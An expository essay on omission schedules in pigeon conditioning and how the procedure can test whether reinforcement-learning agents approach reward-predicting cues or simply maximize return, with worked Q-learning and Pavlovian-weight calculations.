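# Omission schedules as a test of whether artificial agents follow reward cues or maximize reward

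## The pigeon experiment and how it becomes a task for an agent

In an omission schedule, a signal is followed by a reward unless the subject makes a particular response. In the best-known case, a small disc on the wall, called a key, lights up in front of a hungry pigeon. Grain arrives a few seconds later unless the bird pecks the key, in which case the key goes dark and no grain comes. The bird can get every meal by not pecking, yet nearly all the birds in David and Harriet Williams's *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon* (1969) kept pecking.

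An animal could respond to a cue, meaning a stimulus that reliably precedes reward, because of what the cue predicts or because of what the response brings about. In a Pavlovian procedure, the experimenter pairs a cue with an outcome, such as a bell with meat, and delivers the outcome whatever the animal does. In an instrumental procedure, the outcome depends on the animal's action, as when a rat gets food only by pressing a lever. Responses are also called Pavlovian if the prediction governs them and instrumental if their consequences do. Responses are harder to classify than procedures because, as *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) points out, virtually every conditioning situation links the outcome to both a cue and an action. For example, the rat that presses a lever for food also sees the lever just before it eats.

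### From salivation to pecking

The ambiguity arises even with salivation, the response Pavlov studied. A dog that salivates at a tone and then gets food may do so because the tone predicts food, or because salivation has so often come just before food that the food has strengthened the response. In 1965 the psychologist Fred Sheffield separated these explanations with what became known as omission training, in which he withheld the food on any trial where the dog salivated to the signal. The dogs came to salivate anyway. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) recounts that one of them, Vicki, persisted over the course of 800 such trials.

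Dogs may be unable to hold back salivation because it is a reflex, but pecking a key seemed to be a different kind of behavior. B. F. Skinner and his followers had made it one of their two standard examples of instrumental responding, and experimenters normally taught it by shaping, which means rewarding closer and closer approximations to a peck. In 1968 Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins tested whether pigeons would learn to peck without shaping. They lit the key for some seconds and then gave grain, whether or not the bird had pecked. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the lit key within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Birds that got the grain before the light, or light and grain at unrelated times, did not reliably start pecking. Brown and Jenkins called the effect autoshaping. According to Dayan and colleagues, it produces reliable pecking faster than giving food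 only for pecks does.

The cue has to be something the bird can go to. *The effect of redundant contextual stimuli on autoshaping the pigeon's keypeck* (Wasserman, 1973) reports that a white key light readily produced pecking in a brightly lit chamber but did not produce it in a chamber with no other lighting.

Skinner already had an explanation for why animals repeat behavior that isn't required to get food. In 1948 he had fed pigeons every 15 seconds regardless of what they did, and nearly every bird developed some odd, stereotyped routine. He reasoned that the food strengthened whatever a bird happened to be doing when it appeared, which made the bird more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery. This explanation applies the Law of Effect, the principle that reward strengthens the response it follows, to coincidences. It could explain all of an autoshaped bird's pecks at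 the key except the first, since no grain had yet followed a peck.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's procedure but recorded more closely what the birds did and when. Early in the interval between feedings, the pigeons turned in circles, flapped or paced, with different birds doing different things. As the next feeding came near, all four birds on a fixed 12-second schedule came to peck at the wall that held the feeder. If the habit had formed by coincidence, it should have differed between birds. But this evidence is indirect, because food still followed the pecks. The food could have been strengthening them, a possibility that Sheffield's omission rule removes.

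### The four experiments of Williams and Williams

In the Williamses' first experiment, a key lit up for six seconds and grain followed, unless the bird pecked the key. Ten birds were trained under this omission rule from the first pairing of light and food, so pecking the key never produced grain. All ten began to peck, and nine persisted. Three other birds had at first received grain after pecking. When the omission rule replaced that arrangement, they pecked slightly less and then continued for more than a thousand trials. Psychologists call both the procedure and the persistent pecking negative automaintenance.

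The birds lost much of the available food by pecking, but far from all of it. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014), which presents a computer model of the effect, notes that only one pigeon, P19, collected more than 90% of the food. A comparison that Barry Schwartz made with his own pigeons implies that ten of the thirteen birds pecked on fewer than 47% of trials, so most of them ate more often than not. Their pecking also rose and fell over time. Not every laboratory has found pecking this persistent. *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (Sanabria and colleagues, 2006) reported that the omission rule nearly eliminated it.

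The second experiment tested simpler explanations for the pecking. A pigeon that eats by pecking might extend the habit to any bright target (generalization), or it might peck at whatever has just changed. Neither explanation requires the light to have any connection with food. Lesaint and colleagues summarize the result as showing that a key light produced pecking only if it was paired with some food.

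In the third experiment, a second key lit up and went dark together with the first. Pecks at the second key had no effect, so a bird could peck it and still be fed, and the pigeons came to favor it. When the experimenters swapped the roles of the two keys without warning, the birds quickly moved their pecks to the newly harmless one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the pigeons were insensitive to the effects of their pecks. They could not stop pecking, but where they pecked depended on which key made them lose food.

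The fourth experiment added a key that stayed lit all the time. It changed position on the panel after each trial, and pecking it also had no effect. When it was the only key presented, some birds pecked it persistently and others ignored it. When the birds also had a key that lit up just before food, they hardly pecked the constantly lit one, even if pecking the other key cancelled the grain. But the harmless key that lit up intermittently again drew pecks away from the key that cancelled the grain. The pigeons pecked mainly at lights that signalled when food was coming, and a constant light gives little information about that.

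Pecks in the Williamses' procedure may still have earned a hidden reward. A peck turned the key off at once, and on trials without a peck the key went off just as the grain appeared. The darkening of the key might therefore have become rewarding through its pairing with grain (a conditioned reinforcer), in which case every peck earned a small, immediate reward. Schwartz's *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* (1972) tested this idea on four untrained pigeons. He left the key lit until the bird's four seconds of access to grain were over, so that its darkening was paired with the end of the meal. For two of the birds, he also stopped pecks from darkening the key. After a peck, it stayed lit for its full six seconds and then went off without grain.

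The four birds pecked on 47% to 66% of trials, and even the one that pecked least did so more often than most of the Williamses' pigeons. The sample is small, but if darkness had been the reward, pecking should have collapsed rather than increased.

### The same procedure for an artificial agent

Reinforcement learning, the part of computer science that studies learning from reward, has terms that can describe the same problem for a pigeon or a program. An agent is anything that chooses among actions. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as "the key is lit and the feeder is empty", and an action is something it can do there. The reward is a number that the agent receives after an action, here 1 for grain and 0 for none. The agent's policy gives the probability that it will choose each action in each state.

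The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on. Later rewards usually count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Sutton and Barto (2018), in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, define two kinds of value. The state value, v, is the return an agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy. The action value, q, is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action in that state and then follows its policy. The puzzle of the pecking pigeon can be described as a gap between these two values.

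In the simplest version of the task, the cue appears, the agent either approaches it or doesn't, the agent either receives the reward or doesn't, and the trial ends. "Approach" means the response directed at the cue that cancels the reward, which was a peck for the Williamses' pigeons. A small table is enough to distinguish the omission schedule from the two related schedules.

| Procedure | Reward if the agent approaches | Reward if it refrains |
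|---|---|---|
| Autoshaping | 1 | 1 |
| Instrumental training to approach | 1 | 0 |
| Omission schedule | 0 | 1 |

Dayan and colleagues study this two-action omission task with a simple learner whose values all start at zero. After each trial, it moves the value of the cue, v, and the value of the action it just took, q, a fixed fraction of the way toward the reward it received. Suppose the fraction is 0.2. If the agent refrains on the first trial, it gets a reward of 1, and both v and q(refrain) rise from 0 to 0.2. If it approaches on the second trial, it gets no reward, so v falls to 0.16, while q(refrain) stays at 0.2. The value of approaching, q(approach), stays at 0 however many trials there are, because approaching is never rewarded.

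The learner also needs a rule for turning values into choices. A common one is softmax, which favors the better action without always taking it:

p(refrain) = e^(µ·q(refrain)) / (e^(µ·q(refrain)) + e^(µ·q(approach)))

The number µ is the choice steepness. When the true action values are 1 for refraining and 0 for approaching, an agent with µ = 0 ignores these values and refrains half the time. At µ = 1 it refrains on 73% of trials, and at µ = 5 on more than 99%. An agent that chooses by action values alone can therefore still approach on some trials, so a test has to establish how much of the approach is due to randomness.

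The two-action version leaves out much of what the pigeon faces. For example, the pigeon has to avoid pecking the key for six seconds, rather than choose once per trial. A bird with an independent 10% chance of pecking in each second would lose its grain on about 47% of trials.

The bird also has to reach the key before it can peck it, and Lesaint and colleagues include this step in their larger version of the task. When the light comes on, their simulated pigeon can go to the key, go to the feeder or wander about. If it goes to the key but doesn't peck, the food still arrives, though the pigeon has a little farther to go to reach it. The pigeon loses the food only if it touches the key, and the simulation counts nothing but eating as reward.

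Wessells (1974), in *The effects of reinforcement upon the prepecking behaviors of pigeons*, filmed three autoshaped birds and saw them turn toward the key and move closer to it more and more often before they pecked it regularly. He then took two birds that already pecked reliably, and turned off the light and cancelled the grain whenever they entered the quarter of the chamber nearest the key. Both birds stopped approaching altogether. The study was small, and the experimenter judged the birds' position by eye. The result still matters for the Williamses' experiment, because their rule allowed a pigeon to walk up to the lit key, stand with its beak almost touching it, and be fed. Grain could therefore reward approaching the key even though it never rewarded the peck.

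The two-action task closes that gap because approach is a single act that never earns reward. The cue's value settles at the fraction of trials on which the agent refrains, since only those trials earn reward. For an agent that approaches on four trials out of ten, q(approach) = 0 and q(refrain) = 1, but the cue's value is 0.6. The cue keeps predicting reward as long as the agent sometimes refrains.

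If an agent keeps approaching more often than random choice would explain, even though approach has never earned a reward, then something other than reward for approaching seems to sustain the behavior. The obvious candidate is the value of the cue. Dayan and colleagues conclude from the pigeons' persistence that Pavlovian responding is "formally independent from instrumental responding", because food never reinforces the Pavlovian peck.

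## Why an agent that maximizes return should stop approaching

Persistent approach points to a second influence on behavior only if an agent without that influence would stop. It should stop, because refraining earns the reward under both autoshaping and the omission schedule, while approaching earns it only under autoshaping, where the reward comes whatever the agent does. An agent that doesn't know which schedule is in force loses nothing by refraining and may lose the reward by approaching, so it doesn't need to work out the rule to have a reason to stop.

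This gives a return maximizer, an agent whose choices depend only on the expected return of its actions apart from exploration, a reason to refrain and no reason to approach. It can discover this by trial and error. In Q-learning, a method that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, the agent stores a value for each action in each state and corrects it every time it takes that action:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + η [r + γ max q(s′, b) − q(s, a)]

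Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and η the learning rate. The term with "max" is the discounted value of the best action b in the next state, s′. In the two-action omission task the trial ends after one choice, so that term is zero and only two updates remain:

- after refraining: q(refrain) ← q(refrain) + η (1 − q(refrain))
- after approaching: q(approach) ← q(approach) + η (0 − q(approach))

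Wherever the two values start, they head for 1 and 0 as long as the agent goes on trying both actions.

An agent that maximizes return should also stop approaching the key in the larger task of Lesaint and colleagues. With γ = 0.9, going to the feeder by way of the key is worth 10% less than going there directly, because it takes one more step, and pecking is worth nothing. Their model includes a planner that computes these values, and simulated birds that rely mainly on it stop after a few exploratory pecks.

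### The cue stays valuable, but approaching it does not

A softmax learner with µ = 5 ends up refraining on 99.3% of trials, so the value of the cue, v, settles at 0.993, almost as high as the value of free food. The agent can assign the cue this high value and still keep away from it, because v is the value of being in the situation where the cue is lit, not the value of moving toward the cue.

The difference q − v, called the advantage of an action, measures how much better the action is than the agent's usual behavior in that state. The advantage is 1 − 0.993 = 0.007 for refraining and 0 − 0.993 = −0.993 for approaching. The more the cue is worth, the more the agent loses by approaching it. Dayan and colleagues also point out that v does not affect the softmax choice, because subtracting the same number from both action values leaves the probabilities unchanged.

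The cue's value does affect choices made before the cue appears. If pressing a lever turned on the light, a return maximizer would learn to press because pressing would lead to a state worth 0.993. Dayan and colleagues draw the same contrast in animals between the instrumental system, which works to switch the light on, and the Pavlovian system, which approaches the light once it is on. An omission schedule should therefore teach a return maximizer to work hard to produce the cue but not approach it.

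### Relearning after free reward

Suppose the agent has tried both actions many times during autoshaping. Both action values are then 1, and it approaches on half the trials. When the omission rule begins, refraining still earns 1, so q(refrain) stays at 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, each approach multiplies q(approach) by 0.8. The table gives the results for µ = 5.

| Approaches made under the omission rule | q(approach) | Chance of approach on the next trial | Average number of trials to get this far |
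|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 45 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 311 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.007 | – |

Relearning slows over time, as the last column shows, because the agent learns that approaching no longer brings reward only when it approaches, and it approaches less and less often. An agent that starts with both values at zero and has known only the omission rule reaches a 1% chance of approach in about 12 trials, because it has to learn that refraining brings reward, and it refrains more and more often. A test that follows autoshaping therefore has to run much longer before any remaining approaches are informative.

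Even during autoshaping, before the omission rule applies, a return maximizer has no reason to prefer approach, because the reward comes whatever it does. It may still come to prefer approach by accident. If its first reward follows an approach, q(approach) is 0.2 while q(refrain) is still 0, and it will approach on the next trial with a probability of 73%. Another agent, whose first reward follows refraining, will prefer to refrain, and both preferences fade as the two values near 1. This is Skinner's coincidental reinforcement, and it predicts different habits in different individuals. If nearly all agents of some design come to approach a cue during autoshaping, as nearly all of Brown and Jenkins's pigeons did, return doesn't explain the preference.

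### The exploration floor

Once learning is complete, the softmax agent still approaches at a rate of 1/(1 + e^µ), which is called its exploration floor. The floor rises from 0.7% at µ = 5 to nearly 5% at µ = 3. Other choice rules have floors too. An ε-greedy agent picks at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest, so with two actions and ε = 0.1, it still approaches on 5% of trials.

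*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) describes the tradeoff in removing a minimum exploration rate. The agent's actions can become fully optimal if exploration fades away slowly enough, but the agent then adapts to changes more and more slowly. An agent that never stops exploring stays adaptable but never behaves quite optimally.

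The floor can be much higher in a task with several decisions per trial. If a Q-learner with µ = 5 and no discounting has to hold back once a second for six seconds, as the Williamses' pigeons did, it will peck at least once on about 4% of trials. Discounting has a bigger effect. With γ = 0.5 per second, food that arrives at the sixth step is worth only 0.03 at the first, so that is the most the agent can lose by pecking. At µ = 5 it would peck in the first second on 46% of trials. An experimenter might mistake this for a strong attraction to the cue, although the agent's choices depend only on discounted return and exploration. The floor therefore has to be calculated from both µ and the gap between the action values.

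### What the prediction assumes

Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the right values in a far wider class of tasks than this one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a standard form of the theorem, which requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each action must also shrink, slowly enough that they add up to infinity but fast enough that their squares add up to a finite number. The stored values then converge to the optimal ones with probability one. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) used the proof assistant Lean to produce the first computer-checked proof of such a result.

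The learner in the table has a constant learning rate, which violates the condition on squares. It converges anyway because each action always earns the same reward, so there is no noise for a shrinking rate to average out. It meets the condition on trying every action because its action values stay between 0 and 1, which at µ = 5 keeps the probability of each action above about 0.7%.

The theorem covers an agent that can see its current state, stores a separate value for each action in each state, and operates under one fixed rule. Agents that don't meet all three conditions can keep approaching for reasons other than attraction to cues.

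Suppose the same light signals the omission rule on 40% of trials and a rule that rewards only approach on the other 60%, and the agent can't tell which rule is in force. Approaching then earns an average of 0.6 rewards per trial, and refraining earns 0.4. An agent that maximizes return will therefore approach whenever the light comes on, including on the omission trials, where it loses the reward by doing so. Confusing the omission rule with free reward doesn't give the agent a reason to approach, because refraining is rewarded under both.

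Researchers call this kind of confusion aliasing. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) illustrates it with an agent that ends up in a dark room containing either a treasure or a tiger. If the agent relies only on what it currently sees, it treats both rooms as the same state. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) explains that the usual proof that Q-learning converges doesn't apply directly to such agents, although Q-learning still converges under some further assumptions.

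An agent must sometimes refrain to learn that refraining is rewarded. Suppose an agent always takes the action it rates highest and happened to approach on every free-reward trial. It has q(approach) = 1 and q(refrain) = 0, because it has never refrained. Under the omission rule, q(approach) shrinks by a fifth on each trial but never reaches zero, so the agent always rates approach higher. It approaches forever and never gets a reward. Singh and colleagues make the general point that a purely greedy learner need not find the optimum. In this example the cue's value also falls toward zero, so attraction to a valued cue can't be sustaining the approach. A softmax learner with µ = 5 would recover from the same start. Its chance of refraining is less than 1% at first but rises to 37% after ten unrewarded approaches.

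Recovery is harder for agents that learn by policy gradient, which adjust the probabilities of their actions directly instead of choosing by stored action values. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, studied a learner with three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. It started with a 94% probability of choosing the worst action and a 1% probability of choosing the best. The standard method took more than 7,000 iterations to escape this starting point. An action's preference changes at a rate proportional to its current probability, so a good action that the agent hardly ever takes becomes more likely only very slowly. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) reports similar experiments in which agents that started out nearly certain to take one action learned nothing with the regular method.

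Part of the trouble in Mei and Osband's example comes from a third action. Because it is even worse than the action the agent favors, it makes the favored action look good by comparison, and the agent becomes more certain of it. The omission task has no action worse than approaching, so this problem doesn't arise, but learning is still slow. Applied to two actions with rewards 1 and 0, their equation implies that an agent that starts with a 0.1% chance of refraining takes about nine times as long to reach a 50% chance as one that starts at 1%. Free-reward training doesn't prevent such a start, because when both actions earn the same reward, the expected gradient is zero and doesn't make an agent that is nearly certain to approach any less certain.

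**Continuing to learn.** The shrinking learning rates in the convergence theorem help an agent ignore noise, but they make it slow to notice a change. If an agent sets q(approach) to the plain average of all the rewards that have followed approach, then after 1,000 free rewards it would have to approach about 2,000 more times under the omission rule before q(approach) fell to 0.33. An agent with a constant learning rate of 0.2 would need only five approaches. Both agents' values would eventually fall that far, but in an experiment of ordinary length the first agent would look insensitive to consequences.

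Neural networks can also become worse at learning new objectives after long training, a problem called loss of plasticity. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in proximal policy optimization, a widely used policy-gradient method, for agents with continuous actions such as the movements of a robot arm. It linked the loss to a collapse in the spread of actions that the agent tries. Such an agent might fail to relearn because it has stopped exploring and this has made its learning unstable. The switch from autoshaping to omission is normally abrupt, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that making a change gradual can largely prevent the loss.

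The agent has to connect the missing reward with its approach, which may have happened several steps earlier. One-step Q-learning passes value backward only one step at a time. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) illustrates this with simulations. In a six-step omission trial, an agent that starts with all values at zero would have to earn the reward six times before it learned anything about holding back at the first step.

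Errors in credit assignment can also be permanent. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyzes an agent that sees and controls one variable while a second, hidden variable keeps disturbing it. The best policy that used only the visible variable performed 10.4% worse than ideal control. But the learning rule pushed the agent away from that policy, toward one that performed 35% worse still, because the agent's value estimates attributed the hidden variable's effects to the visible one. Giving the agent a memory of past observations didn't help, but letting it count actual rewards over a longer stretch before relying on its estimates did. This control problem had no cues or omission, so the result doesn't predict approach in particular, but it shows that an agent may be able to represent the best policy and still not learn it.

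If approach itself earns a reward, as it does when designers reward an agent for progress toward the cue, q(approach) settles at that amount instead of zero. An agent that maximizes return will then keep approaching if this reward is larger than the one it forfeits.

### Frozen agents and learning agents

When exposing a trained agent to the omission rule, the experimenter can either freeze it, so that nothing it experiences in the test changes its behavior, or let it keep learning. Continued approach means very different things in the two cases.

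A frozen agent can only behave as it did at the end of training. After autoshaping, that behavior could be any mixture of approaching and refraining, since every mixture earned the full reward. If the agent approaches under the omission rule, it loses rewards, but it has never been able to learn from that loss. It may well have maximized return throughout its training.

Frozen agents often behave this way in experiments. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents in a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin and tested the agents without further training, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. In another game, the agents earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training and plentiful in the test, but the agents still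 gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though they didn't need that many. The keys resemble a cue that predicts reward, but the agents had needed to gather them in training, so the result doesn't show that agents approach things merely because reward follows.

A frozen agent's behavior also depends heavily on details of its training. Langosco and colleagues found that agents in the coin game pursued the coin much more reliably if it had been placed at random in just 2% of the training levels. Such a small change probably wouldn't matter so much if the agents' architecture had fixed their preference for running to the end.

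Freezing a network's weights doesn't always stop it from learning. An agent with a memory may have learned during training how to adjust to new rules within an episode, so it can respond to lost rewards without changing its weights. It counts as a learning agent if its memory of earlier trials can affect its next choice, and as a frozen agent if the experimenter wipes that memory after every trial.

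Approach counts against the idea that an agent maximizes the return it has experienced only if it persists while the agent is learning under the omission rule. The Williamses ran a test of this kind on three pigeons that they had first fed after pecks, and the pigeons kept pecking for more than a thousand trials. The learner in the table, with µ = 5 and a learning rate of 0.2, would approach about 16 times in its first thousand trials under the omission rule. If an agent with those settings could see the rule's effects, try both actions and learn from the results, but still approached 300 times in those trials, the return from its actions would not explain its behavior.

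## The case for a built-in tendency to approach valued cues

Dayan and colleagues propose a second, Pavlovian controller alongside the instrumental one to explain persistent approach. Both attach value to the same reward, but the instrumental controller can learn any action that produces it, while the Pavlovian controller has "a somewhat rigid and impoverished set of actions", mostly approach and withdrawal.

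In the model of Dayan and colleagues, a pigeon that loses grain by pecking has only one goal, getting grain, but one of its controllers can serve that goal only by making the pigeon approach whatever predicts grain. In some theories of self-control, by contrast, a short-sighted emotional system and a far-sighted deliberating one pursue different goals.

### The choice rule

Write N for refraining ("no-go") and G for approaching ("go"). The instrumental controller rates the two actions by their advantages, qN − v and qG − v. The Pavlovian controller adds the value of the cue, v, to approaching and adds nothing to refraining. The Pavlovian weight, ω, is its share of control, from 0 to 1, and the instrumental controller has the rest. The two actions then have these total strengths:

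- refraining: (1 − ω)(qN − v)
- approaching: (1 − ω)(qG − v) + ωv

With two options, a softmax choice depends only on the difference between the totals. Subtracting the second from the first removes v from the instrumental part, as before, but leaves it in the Pavlovian part:

(1 − ω)(qN − qG) − ωv

Multiplying this by the choice steepness µ and applying the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), gives the probability of refraining:

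p(N) = σ(µ((1 − ω)(qN − qG) − ωv))

This is the ordinary softmax learner when ω = 0. When ω = 1, only the value of the cue matters.

If refraining were the built-in response, the last term would have a plus sign, and the agent would learn the omission task faster. Dayan and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain that autoshaping produces pecking so quickly because the built-in response is also the useful one.

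### Where the agent settles

Once the agent has learned the task, qN = 1, qG = 0 and v equals p(N), its rate of refraining. Writing p for both v and p(N) gives

p = σ(µ((1 − ω) − ωp))

The solution at µ = 5 is about 0.96 for ω = 0.2 and 0.38 for ω = 0.8. At ω = 2/3 it is exactly 0.5 for any µ, because p = 0.5 makes the bracketed term zero.

The agent with ω = 0.8 settles at an intermediate rate because the rewards it earns by refraining raise v, which strengthens its pull to approach. Suppose it has lately refrained on 90% of trials, so that v = 0.9. The choice rule then gives it a 7% chance of refraining on the next trial. It starts to approach and loses rewards, which lowers v and weakens the pull. Once v has dropped to 0.1, its chance of refraining is 65%. The two tendencies balance when it refrains on 38% of trials. Dayan and colleagues remark that such competition can produce oscillations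 in some animals, though they didn't simulate these oscillations.

The equation has a further consequence, which they don't report. It can be rearranged as

ln(p/(1 − p))/µ = (1 − ω) − ωp

As µ grows and random choice disappears, the left side shrinks to zero unless p is close to 0 or 1. If ω is greater than 1/2, the right side must also shrink to zero, so p tends to (1 − ω)/ω. If ω is less than 1/2, even a cue worth a full reward can't outweigh the action values, so the right side is positive for every p, and p tends to 1.

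The table gives the approach rates calculated from the equation. The second column is for autoshaping, where the action values and v all equal 1, so the probability of approach is σ(µω).

| ω | Free reward, µ = 5 | Omission, µ = 5 | Omission, µ = 20 | Omission, no random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 4.5% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 88% | 20% | 1.6% | 0% |
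| 0.6 | 95% | 43% | 38% | 33% |
| 2/3 | 97% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 62% | 70% | 75% |
| 1 | 99% | 76% | 89% | 100% |

A weak Pavlovian channel can therefore leave no lasting trace under the omission rule. An agent with ω = 0.4 and µ = 20 approaches on fewer than 2% of omission trials, although it would approach on nearly every trial if the reward came whether or not it approached. An experimenter who saw only the omission phase might conclude that the channel didn't exist. An experimenter could also infer a channel that isn't there, because an agent with no Pavlovian channel and a µ of about 3 would approach on 4.5% of trials, the same rate as an agent with ω = 0.2 and µ = 5.

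### Approach that leads away from food

Approaching a cue can be harmful even when it doesn't cancel the reward. Dayan and colleagues show this in a simulated maze of 8 by 12 squares, with food just inside an n-shaped fence. The agent already knows the best route to the food from every square. Then a light that used to accompany food comes on elsewhere in the maze, and the agent combines its tendencies to go to the food and to the light, again weighted by ω.

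With a small ω, the agent still heads for the food. With a large ω, it goes to the light from almost anywhere. At intermediate values, the result depends on where the agent starts. The light then has a surrounding region, termed an "event horizon" in the paper, from which the agent will probably visit the light before the food. The agent might still reach the food afterwards, in which case the light only delays its meal. The simulation involves no learning, and the light has the same nominal value as the food.

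The simulated agent's approach to the light is also too sophisticated. For convenience, Dayan and colleagues gave the Pavlovian controller the shortest route to the light, including any detour around the fence. They suspected that real Pavlovian approach is cruder and heads straight for the target, citing an observation from Wolfgang Köhler's *The Mentality of Apes* (1925).

Köhler stood a dog behind a wire fence and threw food over it. The dog ran around the fence at once when the food landed some distance away, but when he dropped the food just beyond the wire, it stayed where it was and kept pushing its nose against the fence. It evidently knew how to make the detour, but the closeness of the food seemed to prevent it. Köhler thought that the dog's concentration on the smell had blocked the idea of going around. His hens did worse and kept rushing at the wire even when they knew most of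 the way around. These are descriptions of a few animals, without counts of trials. They fit a direct pull toward food, but the pull here depends on distance, which the two-action equation leaves out.

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, reported an experiment in which some chicks had to walk away from food to reach it. He put hungry chicks, four days old when their training began, in a straight runway with a food cup they had learned to eat from. A motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so a step toward it left it one step farther away, and a step back brought it one step closer. For the other 20, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could catch up with it by walking farther than usual.

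Each chick had a hundred trials over ten days, and one minute per trial to reach the cup. The chicks that had to walk away succeeded on 22% of trials when their whole visible surroundings moved with the cup, and on 35% when the cup moved alone. The comparison groups succeeded on 94% and 99%. Weakness or lack of hunger can't explain the failures, because the same chicks nearly always reached the cup once it stood still.

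Failure to learn doesn't fully explain the chicks' poor performance. When only the cup moved, a piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the spot where chick and cup would meet. The chicks learned to walk to the tape, turn around and eat, and all but one at some point did this four times in a row from the farthest starting position. Then they got worse, because they began to turn toward the cup too early and chased it away. They had solved the problem by approaching the tape instead of the cup, but they stopped doing this reliably as the food drew them back.

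One chick in the harder condition did succeed on all but 6 of its last 60 trials. It stepped sideways along the runway with its neck stretched and its eyes above the cup, and lowered its head only when the glitter tape was in front of it. If it looked down too soon, it chased the cup like the others.

Hershberger explained the chicks' behavior by feedback control rather than Pavlovian values. He argued that a chick selects what it wants to see grow larger and that its legs follow automatically, through the kind of feedback a thermostat uses. When the apparatus reversed the effect of walking, the same feedback drove the chick farther and farther from the cup. The theory of Dayan and colleagues also includes a fixed link between wanting to be near something and walking toward it, but in their theory, unlike his, the pull depends on a learned value. The experiment didn't test this difference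 because it didn't vary the value of the food. The chase was also occasionally rewarded, unlike a peck under an omission schedule, because the chicks sometimes snatched a beakful from the cup as it moved off.

### Labelling approach as the built-in response

Approach differs from the other action in the equation only because Dayan and colleagues attached ωv to it. They acknowledge that from the viewpoint of reinforcement learning the choice between the two actions is "purely arbitrary". The model shows how a bias toward approach would affect behavior, but it doesn't explain why the bias favors approach or why a pigeon's approach ends in a peck.

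Calling this tendency built-in requires evidence that animals don't approach signals for food only because approaching food has always been rewarded. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, provided such evidence by force-feeding chicks from hatching. The birds never had a chance to approach or peck at food or water, and an omission rule kept them from doing so during the experiment. They still approached a lit key that signalled food or water, and directed feeding or drinking movements at it. They didn't do this when the key signalled sand, or when it lit up at times unrelated to food or water. So for chicks at least, both the target and the form of the response seem to come from something other than a history of rewarded approach to food.

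Dayan and Seymour, in *Values and actions in aversion*, describe Pavlovian responses in general as powerful but inflexible alternatives to learned ones, which evolution has specified in advance. They spare an animal the burden of learning. An artificial agent did not evolve, so its built-in responses must come from a designer or from earlier training.

Recent models use both methods. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) adapted the 2006 equations to fear, with withdrawal from pain as the built-in response. In their human task, they designated one action as withdrawal. In their simulated mazes, they trained an agent on the punishments alone, starting from random places, and then fixed the resulting actions as its reflexes. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues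 (2026) built cue-driven approach and avoidance into simulated agents that search for a hidden target, using features of radio signals as the cues. The complete system learned faster and spent less time in areas of high uncertainty than standard methods did.

Those simulations show that an engineer might have good reasons to install such a channel, but not that an agent without one would develop it. If a designer writes ωv into the choice rule and the agent then keeps approaching the cue under an omission schedule, that behavior only reflects the term the designer added.

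### What sets the Pavlovian weight

The second weakness is that ω is a free parameter. At µ = 5, values of ω between 0 and 1 can produce any rate of approach from 0.7% to 76%. If a pigeon chose once per trial with that µ and pecked on 47% of trials, ω would be about 0.64, but another rate would have given another ω, so a single final rate of approach can't test the model.

The free-reward phase gives the product µω, and adding the omission phase gives µ and ω separately. For example, approach on 95% of free-reward trials and 43% of omission trials implies that µ = 5 and ω = 0.6. The equation must then predict, without further adjustment, what the agent will do if the reward changes.

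Doubling the reward doubles both the action values and the value of the cue, which has the same effect as doubling µ. In an agent with ω = 0.6, the rate of approach should fall slightly, from 43% to 40%. With ω = 0.8, it should rise, from 62% to 66%. An agent without a Pavlovian channel should make fewer errors when each error forfeits a larger reward. These predictions follow from the equation and assume that µ and ω stay the same. Dayan and colleagues didn't test them.

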